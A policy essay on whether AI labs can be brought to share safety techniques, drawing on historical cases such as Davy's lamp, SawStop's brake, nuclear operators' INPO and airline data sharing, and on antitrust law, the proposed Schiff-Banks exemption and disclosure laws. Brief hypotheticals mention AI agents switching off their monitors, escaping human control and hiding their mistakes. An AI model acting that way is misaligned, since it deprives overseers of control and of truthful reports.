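On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. Miners worked by candlelight, and the flames could ignite methane leaking from the coal. A local society asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. In December 1815 he found that fine wire gauze around a flame let light out but absorbed so much heat that the flame could not ignite the gas outside. A lamp built this way passed its first test in a mine the next month.

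Davy published his safety lamp results and never applied for a patent. John Buddle, a mining engineer who supported him, later recalled telling Davy that a patent could have earned him £5,000 or £10,000 a year. Davy replied that he had enough money and that his only aim was to serve humanity. Historians give more self-interested reasons. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, writes that Davy held back in case the patent was successfully challenged by George Stephenson, a colliery engineer who had developed his own safety lamp at about the same time. Davy then began to speak of giving his invention freely. Ruston, in *Humphry Davy in 1816*, also doubts that a patent claim would have succeeded, and adds that Davy, by then a knight with a wealthy wife, avoided making money from science because of his social position.

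Davy therefore lost little by sharing, and he gained a good deal. Mine owners gave him silver plate worth £2,500, and he became a baronet in 1818. Like Merton's scientists, he gave up control in return for credit, and he fought hard for it. He insulted Stephenson in private letters, while officers of the Royal Society publicly rejected Stephenson's claims.

Davy did not patent his lamp, so anybody could make one. If he had patented it and demanded royalties, every mine owner would have known. *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, Buddle's 1829 testimony to the House of Lords, puts the lamp's price at only five or six shillings. Buddle also told the Lords that the loss of life had stayed about the same on average over 34 years, although miners had used the lamp for nearly half of that time. He thought this was because owners now worked dangerous mines that they could not have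 worked without it.

James reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the region fell steeply after 1815. Both accounts can be true, because the lamp also let owners dig more coal. The owners responded to better safety by taking more risk, as the AI labs do in Gan's model.

### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo probably let its rivals use its patented design for the three-point seat belt, but accounts differ on when. In the popular story, Volvo invented the belt in 1959 and immediately gave the patent away to save lives, but the patent may have been worth less than this suggests.

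Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, filed for a Swedish patent on a three-point seat belt on 29 August 1958, according to the German patent office (DPMA) history *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. His belt held the chest and hips, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. But according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether the belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed. Engineers at Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, had also designed a seat belt in the 1950s after a rise in accidents among its travelling staff. Andréasson and Bäckström write in *The seat belt* that their work included a three-point version.

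Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* claims that the company gave the patent for its three-point seat belt "for free to the world". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to about 1963, by which time every new Volvo had front seat belts. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction accepts the story and quotes an account that says Volvo opened the patent "immediately". However, it traces the wording of a viral version to a 2013 article. Two patent offices describe the invention without mentioning a free release.

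Sweden's patent office had doubted the validity of the patent Volvo gave up. More than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden already had seat belts of some kind by 1961, according to DPMA. The patent still had value, because Bohlin's belt was much safer than the older ones and a licence might have earned money abroad. In return for giving it up, Volvo gained a reputation for safety, and it still tells the story in its publicity.

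Opening the seat belt design did not ensure that people used it. When Vattenfall had asked its vehicle suppliers to fit belts, they argued that belts would scare motorists by suggesting that cars were dangerous. West Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and made wearing them compulsory from 1976, but only about 60% of people did. The rate passed 90% only after August 1984, when the government introduced a fine of 40 marks. Sharing patents may even slow progress. The US government accused American carmakers of using their patent-sharing agreement on pollution-control devices to delay the technology.

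### SawStop's brake

In 1999 Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw that stops when it touches skin. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. When a finger touches the blade, it absorbs part of the signal, and the drop releases a spring that pushes an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds, so the user gets a small cut instead of losing the finger. American emergency departments treat about 30,000 people a year for table-saw blade injuries.

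Gass first offered his saw brake to the big toolmakers. In 2002 Ryobi came close to signing a licence with a royalty of 3% of a saw's wholesale price, rising to 8% if most of the industry adopted the brake, but the deal collapsed. Gass believed that manufacturers feared lawsuits, because once one company sold a saw with a brake, people who lost fingers on other saws could argue that those saws were defective. Manufacturers complained about the brake's cost and reliability, and about the royalty. Gass and his partners began selling their own saws under the SawStop name in 2004. They had also petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator, to require this kind of technology on every table saw. Their competitors objected that such a rule would give SawStop a monopoly.

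In 2015 Bosch launched a table saw that detected skin, as SawStop's did, but dropped the blade below the table undamaged. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which ruled in 2017 that Bosch had infringed two of its patents and barred imports of the saw. Bosch withdrew it from the American market. SawStop had used patents on its own safety device to remove a rival one from sale, which is the harm that a norm against withholding should prevent.

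SawStop's defence is that it offered licences and the industry turned them down. Without patents, Gass might not have been able to raise the money to build the saws himself, and then nobody would have had the brake. This is the best argument for patents on safety techniques, but it is a stronger case for charging a reasonable royalty than for keeping Bosch's saw off the market.

In February 2024 SawStop promised to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public as soon as a federal rule requiring the technology took effect. Competitors pointed out that SawStop owned many other patents. The Commission withdrew the proposed rule in 2025, so the condition was never met. Such a promise can help a regulator by weakening the objection that a safety rule would create a monopoly. But this one also served SawStop's interests, because the rule would have forced its competitors to add the cost of a brake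 to their cheaper saws. If an AI lab promised to open its patent on a monitoring technique once the government required monitoring, competitors would be no better off until then.

The Bosch case was public, so everyone could see what SawStop was doing, but its competitors had no way to punish it. The courts instead penalized Ryobi, which had not adopted the brake. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw, after his lawyers argued that the company could have used technology like Gass's. An appeals court upheld the award.

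SawStop had much more to lose from sharing than Davy or Volvo, because the brake was its whole business. Davy did not need the money, and Volvo sold cars whether or not its rivals had the same belt.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, happened partly because a warning had not reached the people who needed it. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the warning never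 reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry had no reliable way to pass it on, though nobody had hidden it for commercial gain.

In December 1979 the American nuclear power industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of faults and near misses, works out which ones matter to other plants, and sends recommendations to every plant. About every two years it also sends a team of inspectors, some borrowed from other operators, to watch the staff at work and check whether the plant has followed earlier recommendations. The team grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

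*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book and the main study of INPO, describes how these grades influence companies. INPO keeps the grades from the public, which makes it easier for plants to be candid. But it discusses them at a private annual meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run company has to face colleagues who know its grades. Those colleagues have good reason to care, because Three Mile Island showed them that one company's accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

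Embarrassment did not always work quickly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the company's management and pressed its board to act, which helped to remove the company's two most senior executives in 1988. Rees argues that INPO's influence depends on companies knowing that the NRC can step in.

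Operators also have a financial reason to care about one another's plants. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law makes all reactor owners contribute, currently more than $150 million per reactor. AI labs have no comparable arrangement. A scheme like this would raise L, the lab's own loss from a rival's disaster, in the inequality for a lab's decision to share.

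Safety improved after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC had caught the damage as it developed.

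These companies also had little to lose by sharing. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies whose prices the states set, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. AI labs compete for the same customers, and would still do so if they copied INPO's inspections.

### Airlines' safety data

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but American aviation had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

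The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before passing reports on. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty, even if it learns of the mistake in another way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

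Aviation's reporting system relies more on rewarding reports than on punishing silence. Suppose a pilot drifts below her assigned altitude and doesn't know whether a controller noticed. If she says nothing, she may lose her licence for a month or two. If she reports it, she probably won't, and other pilots can learn why it happened. An AI company could similarly promise leniency to employees who report safety failures, though it could not protect them from a government investigation unless the government agreed.

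Airlines also share data as companies. Many collect reports from their staff and record speed, height and other measurements on ordinary flights. Since 2007 they have pooled much of this data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds it. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the average for all participants, but cannot look up a named competitor's rate. Participants agree not to use the pooled data to punish anyone or to gain a commercial advantage.

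Under these rules, airlines have little to lose by sharing. They rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, perhaps because any mention of crashes puts passengers off flying, so revealing what they have learned gives away little competitive advantage. Self-driving-car companies, by contrast, regard their crash data as a competitive advantage. Participation in the airline programme is voluntary, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if an airline held some data back, so the programme works mainly because airlines have little reason to withhold.

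Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better aircraft, navigation and training contributed to this record, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to data sharing. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when aeroplanes and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport. In 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Nobody had acted on this information in time. Collecting reports of AI incidents will not prevent accidents either unless somebody has the job of looking for patterns and the power to insist on changes.

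### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and running plants safely, and they exchanged advice on how to do this. Members' main duty was to improve their own plants, so the programme is a better test of how companies enforce a norm than of how willingly they share know-how.

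For its first decade or more, Responsible Care had almost no enforcement. Companies reported their own progress and did not need outside verification, and the association did not expel members for falling behind. Members could use the programme's logo at little cost without following its codes, which could be expensive.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 chemical plants owned by some 1,500 companies. American plants have to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally release. They counted a plant that released more than this as dirtier than average, which let them compare members with non-members without penalising members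 for owning larger plants.

Members polluted more for their size than non-members, and they improved more slowly. Pollution was falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully report progress while its competitors outside the programme did better. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

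There are other possible explanations. Non-members may have copied methods that members developed, in which case the comparison missed some of the programme's benefit. Companies also report their own releases, and some may have reported more honestly than others. But a later study using different statistical methods, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), also found against the programme. It compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

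The same two economists found a better result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. The difference may come from how much each failure harms the company. An explosion can destroy a plant, kill its workers and be heard by everyone nearby, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people, few of whom notice. If so, members followed the codes where doing so also protected their own property. That would be encouraging for safety techniques that prevent embarrassing product failures, but discouraging for those that prevent only harm to outsiders.

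The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. That fixed the most obvious weakness, but both of these later studies end in 2001, so they can't show whether it helped. A company earns the certificate by having a system for managing safety and pollution, whether or not it pollutes less than its competitors.

Some evidence suggests that expulsion matters. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, tended to attract that industry's more polluting companies, while the forest-products programme, whose association had expelled members for not complying, attracted cleaner ones. A company that means to ignore the rules has less reason to join if it may be publicly expelled.

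Responsible Care did improve how investors saw the industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (King and Michael Barnett, 2008) found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies' share prices after the programme began. A shared reputation gave companies a reason to create the programme, but members could protect that reputation without cleaning up any faster than non-members. AI labs have the same temptation, because a well-publicised forum or pledge may calm investors and politicians even if its members share very little.

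### French chefs

The law gives chefs little protection against copying. Copyright generally does not stop anyone from cooking a dish, and chefs seldom patent recipes. Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel studied how French chefs manage without it in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems* (2008). They interviewed accomplished chefs and then surveyed others who ran restaurants listed in the Michelin guide. The chefs generally followed three norms:

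- a chef must not copy another chef's recipe exactly;
- a chef who learns a secret from a colleague must not pass it on without permission;
- a chef must credit the person who created an important recipe.

Chefs often asked one another for technical help, such as how to get a particular texture, and usually received it. But they were less willing to help a colleague who had broken the norms. The offender also lost standing, which matters to people who compete for stars and for the respect of other chefs. A chef could punish a colleague without a court or a contract by not answering the next question, which took almost no effort.

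The punishment works because chefs can see breaches. A copied dish appears on a menu, where critics and customers may recognise it. In 2006 members of an online food forum compared photographs and noticed that a Melbourne restaurant's dishes closely resembled those of well-known American restaurants. Its chef had visited one of them to learn. Chefs also belong to a small community where news spreads, and a chef who needs advice today will probably need it again.

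But the chefs' norms don't oblige anybody to share. They protect those who do, by making it less likely that a colleague will copy the recipe, reveal it or take the credit. This is still useful, because people share more when they expect others to treat them fairly. Labs could adopt similar norms for private exchanges, and refuse to tell a lab anything more if it leaked a finding or presented it as its own. This would not help a university or small developer with nothing to offer in return.

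### Five conditions compared

The table scores each case, by judgement rather than measurement, on five conditions that might help a sharing norm work. A breach means withholding know-how, except for Responsible Care, where it means ignoring the codes, and for the chefs, where it means copying a recipe, passing on a secret or failing to give credit. "Repeated dealings" means that the same people or companies keep needing one another. "Shared reputation" means that one member's failure harms the others.

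| Case | Visible breaches | Repeated dealings | Shared reputation | Credible sanctions | Low cost of sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davy's lamp | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | Yes | Open to all, but miners went into more dangerous mines |
| Volvo's seat belt | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Probably | Open to rivals, but drivers were slow to use it |
| SawStop's brake | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Rivals did not license it, and SawStop blocked Bosch's version |
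| Nuclear operators | Yes, to inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting exchange and fewer shutdowns |
| Airline data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Lasting exchange, though users missed some warnings |
| Responsible Care before certification | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Members cut pollution more slowly, but had fewer accidents |
| French chefs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Selective exchange among those who follow the norms |

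Chemical companies had repeated dealings and a shared reputation, but Responsible Care still disappointed, so those two conditions are not enough. The chefs' example suggests that a group can do without a shared reputation if its members know one another and can easily punish offenders. It is harder to judge whether a group can do without repeated dealings, because every long-running system in the table had them.

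It is hard to separate the effect of visible breaches from that of credible sanctions in these cases, because nuclear operators had both and chemical companies had neither. SawStop's conduct was visible and went unpunished, but it also had more to lose from sharing than any other owner in the table, so the lack of sanctions may not explain why it didn't share. We also can't tell from these cases how much sharing norms depend on government. The NRC backed INPO, and the FAA agreed not to punish pilots who reported their mistakes, but chemical companies had a regulator too.

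Know-how spread widely where owners lost little by sharing it, with or without sanctions. But no case had visible breaches, strong sanctions and owners who depended on their know-how to beat competitors. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The chefs come closest, but they may keep their most valuable recipes to themselves. A lab whose safety technique wins it customers would also depend on its know-how to compete, so we can't tell from these industries whether the threat of punishment would persuade it to share.

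## What does the law forbid, permit or require?

A lab can usually give away a safety technique without breaking any law. Legal trouble is more likely when rival labs agree on what to share or when to release their products, because such agreements can break competition law (antitrust law in the United States). Other laws require labs to disclose some of their models' risks, but none requires them to give rivals their methods for reducing those risks.

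### How competition law judges cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They treat some, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal per se, so the companies lose even if they had a good reason. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The federal government, the states and private parties can all sue, and a private party that wins can normally collect three times its losses.

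A professional norm that restricts competition can break antitrust law even if its supporters sincerely want to protect the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics once forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument and ruled against the ban in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A norm of sharing safety know-how is easier to defend under antitrust law, because it helps competitors and doesn't stop them from competing.

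A lab that decides on its own to publish a safety method runs little risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.

Sharing a method privately is somewhat riskier, mainly because the labs might also reveal other information. Two labs could safely discuss how to stop an agent from switching off its monitor. If they also told each other when they planned to release their next models, each could slow down without fear of losing customers to the other. Felstead notes that even access to an unreleased model might let a rival work out commercial plans. But he thinks joint red teaming and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts might well uphold most such cooperation.

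Agreeing to delay a product is the legally riskiest of the three, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for labs to pause some of their work when tests show a model has dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
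| Labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable, because a court might treat it as illegal per se |
| Each lab promises the same outside auditor that it will pause when any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs' case |
| A law requires the pause | None |

In Alaga and Schuett's proposal, labs that pause also stop publishing related research. A coordinated pause could therefore include an agreement to withhold findings, some of which might be safety know-how.

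A sharing norm has the same legal advantage as a voluntary pause, because labs can respond to disapproval without agreeing on anything. But if several labs agreed to cut off a rival for keeping its findings secret, the rival could accuse them of a boycott. It would be safer for each lab to decide for itself whom to stop helping, as French chefs do.

### The carmakers who shared their patents

An agreement to share technology can also be an agreement to delay it, as the US government alleged in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. In 1955, after scientists had linked Los Angeles's smog to cars, American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution-control devices without royalties. Each could then use the best device any other had patented, which is what a sharing norm is supposed to achieve.

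In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and that the patent agreement was part of the conspiracy. According to the complaint, the carmakers could have fitted a device for controlling engine fumes to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to try to delay new exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California then approved devices from companies outside the car industry, and the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models after all.

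The carmakers settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about devices they were developing. It also required them to license the patents they had shared to anyone who asked, free of charge. The government supported free access to finished inventions but objected to an agreement that removed each company's reason to get ahead.

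AI labs would therefore face less legal risk by publishing finished techniques for everyone than by sharing unfinished work only with each other. Not agreeing to adopt a technique on the same date would also reduce that risk. The outside suppliers showed California that exhaust controls were available sooner than the carmakers had claimed. If only a few labs know how well a safety technique works, a regulator has no such outside source.

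### Paying for inventions that everyone can use

Even without a secret plan to delay, free sharing gave each carmaker less reason to invent. A company that spent heavily on a better device had to let its rivals use it, and regulators might then require every company to fit one. A duty to share safety know-how could likewise discourage AI labs from developing it.

Suppose a technique costs a lab $300 million to develop. It would save the lab $200 million by preventing faults in its own products, and earn it another $250 million if competitors didn't have it. The table uses these invented figures to show how different rules would affect the lab.

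| Rule | Result for the lab | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It may keep the technique to itself | Gains $150 million | Other labs' models stay less safe |
| It must share without payment | Loses $100 million | It may never develop the technique |
| It must share, but three rivals each pay $50 million | Gains $50 million | Somebody has to set the price |
| It must share, but wins a prize of $150 million | Gains $50 million | Somebody has to judge which techniques deserve a prize |
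| It must share, but public funds pay half the cost | Gains $50 million | The public pays even if the research fails |

Under paid licences, the companies that benefit pay, but the price can cause long disputes, as SawStop's royalty did. A prize rewards only success, and works best when judges can easily measure it. That is hard for techniques meant to prevent rare disasters, because one that does well in tests may fail to prevent a real one. Public funding suits this kind of research better, and the funder can make publication a condition of the grant, as the funders of the Human Genome Project did.

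Labs would develop much safety know-how without an extra reward. If the technique in the example cost $150 million instead of $300 million, the lab would develop it for its own products even if it had to share it for free. Incident reports take little work to produce, since the incident has already happened. But a lab that must publish bad test results may run fewer tests, so a duty to publish results works better if the law also requires the tests.

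### American guidance since 2000

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines created "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would normally presume lawful. One covered competitors whose combined market share was 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead expects that neither would have helped the leading AI labs much, because there are so few of them.

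The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral's critical essay on cooperation between labs. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". Comments closed in May, and the agencies had issued no replacement when the essay appeared.

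Labs still have some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Courts must judge a contract for joint research under the rule of reason. If the labs also notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can collect only actual losses, not three times as much. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover labs that designed red-teaming procedures together or exchanged technical benchmarks. It wouldn't cover an agreement to delay a product, because it excludes restrictions on what the partners sell. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the protection as partial.

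A lab can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can say that it doesn't intend to, say that it will, or decline to answer. Felstead suggests that labs may not have asked partly because they fear the department would decline to answer. Even after a favourable reply, the department can change its mind and private parties can sue. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the process often takes months, which is too slow if labs have just discovered a dangerous flaw in several models.

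### The proposed exemption

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging labs to slow the development of their most advanced models. He wanted a limited antitrust exemption so labs could cooperate more closely on safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had proposed one in July. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create an antitrust safe harbour, a legal rule that protects specified cooperation between competitors from competition-law liability. It would cover two activities:

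- exchanging information or assistance about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control;
- agreeing to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if the companies first give the Justice Department written notice.

A company that received information would have to use it to reduce those risks and limit its use for anything else. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had any other purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop them if it showed their cooperation was likely to increase the overall danger.

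These conditions fit warnings better than techniques. Suppose one lab teaches another how to stop agents from escaping human control. The exchange seems to qualify for the exemption, but it would also make the second lab's agents more reliable and easier to sell. An opponent could argue that the exemption didn't apply because better sales were a substantial purpose of the exchange. The bill probably wouldn't cover methods for preventing everyday faults, such as careless medical advice, so labs sharing those methods would have to rely on the ordinary rule of reason.

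The bill also goes well beyond sharing know-how, since it would let rivals agree to delay their products. The Justice Department would have to keep their notices from the public, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn of such an agreement. The bill's express ban on fixing prices and dividing up markets applies to sharing know-how but not to agreements to delay products, although both would still have to be solely for safety.

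In June Representative Bob Latta had proposed adding a very similar exemption to the annual defence bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Members of Congress often attach other measures to that bill because it almost always passes. By September the Schiff-Banks proposal had become part of a defence bill, according to an unnamed person cited in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year.

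This did not turn the exemption into law. The House passed its version of the defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* attributes the delay to disputes over Iran and military spending, not AI. In late November members of Congress were still discussing what the final bill should contain, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

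### Do labs need an exemption?

The labs disagree. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, Claims Journal reported. Google endorsed the Schiff-Banks bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), praising the bill for giving the industry clear rules for sharing information about threats.

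Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation even when it is lawful. Just Security's main example is the lack of a coordinated response to foreign companies that copy American models by training on their answers. But in April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentioned a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already cooperating to stop such copying. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief wouldn't comment, but said his division monitored such matters. A remark like that could lead a cautious lawyer to advise against sharing, even if the department never sued.

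Officials have mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, published by Mondaq, quotes Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant that leading labs wanted protection from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, said in mid-September that no lab had asked for a meeting. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

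Critics fear that an exemption would protect a cartel. A lab that helps set a safety standard can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market, as aicentral points out. Suppose three large labs agreed that nobody should release a model without a test that cost $50 million. The test might catch real dangers, but it would also keep out a small company that had a cheaper way to find them. Private exchanges can also favour large labs. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members.

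These criticisms apply much more to joint delays and standards than to giving away a technique, so labs that only want to share know-how have a weaker case for an exemption. Official guidance would probably be enough for them. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and Woodward has said that the government might update this guidance to cover AI. Guidance doesn't bind private parties who sue, but courts can take it into account.

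Labs that want to agree on a slowdown need legislation more, because a court might treat their agreement as illegal per se. Congress could consider that legislation separately. It could also require labs that receive protection for private exchanges to offer the techniques they exchange to smaller developers on reasonable terms. The Schiff-Banks bill contains no such condition, so a few leading labs could share techniques with each other under its protection and still withhold them from everyone else.

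### What disclosure laws require

Antitrust law can permit labs to share safety know-how but can't require them to. Three recent sets of rules do require some disclosure and, unlike the White House accord, they carry penalties.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which follows it closely, takes effect in January 2027.

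| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a large lab publish? | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | Its safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessment | Much the same as in California |
| What must it tell the government? | The fuller framework and model reports, and serious incidents | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models it uses internally | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
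| What may it leave out of the published version? | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger security or the public | Much the same as in California |
| Must it give safety methods to other labs? | No | No | No |

As with the professional codes, a duty to disclose a risk doesn't include a duty to share the remedy. Suppose a lab discovers that its agents sometimes hide their mistakes, and builds a monitor that detects this. In California, it might publish how it assesses this risk and mention that it uses a monitor. Other labs would learn that the problem exists and that somebody has found a way to reduce it, but not what data the lab used to train the monitor, how often the monitor fails, or how to build one.

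Trade secret exceptions make this gap hard to close. The more a safety method would help other labs, the more valuable it is as a secret, and the more easily its owner can justify removing it from a public report. SB 53 lets the owner do so for commercial value alone, which would be a poor reason under a sharing norm.

California puts some limits on these redactions. A lab must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and it must keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. These rules discourage false excuses for redacting, but they don't give a competitor the missing method. In Europe, the regulator may receive a detailed description of a lab's safeguards, but the AI Act requires the regulator to protect trade secrets, so it can't freely pass the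 description on.

From 2027 California must publish an annual summary of the incidents that labs report, without identifying the labs. If the summary shows that several labs had the same failure, others could learn to look for it. But a yearly summary would come too late for an urgent problem and might leave out the technical details that engineers need.

Federal law could change these rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require labs to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The original version would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a national one. According to Kasanmascheff, a revised outline from 19 November would generally let states keep enforcing laws that are at least as protective as the federal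 law. The duties in both accounts concern information about models and their risks, so the bill probably wouldn't require labs to share their safety methods either.

### Making a patent owner share

A government can also grant a compulsory licence, which is permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for payment. The US Clean Air Act has allowed this since 1970, a year after the carmakers' settlement. Under section 308, the Environmental Protection Agency can ask the attorney general to seek a licence for a company that has to meet certain pollution limits. The attorney general must find that:

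1. the company needs the patented invention to comply, and cannot reasonably get access to it;
2. there is no reasonable alternative;
3. the lack of access may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

A federal court can then order the owner to license the patent on reasonable terms. The owner still earns some money from the invention, and the competitor can meet the safety rule.

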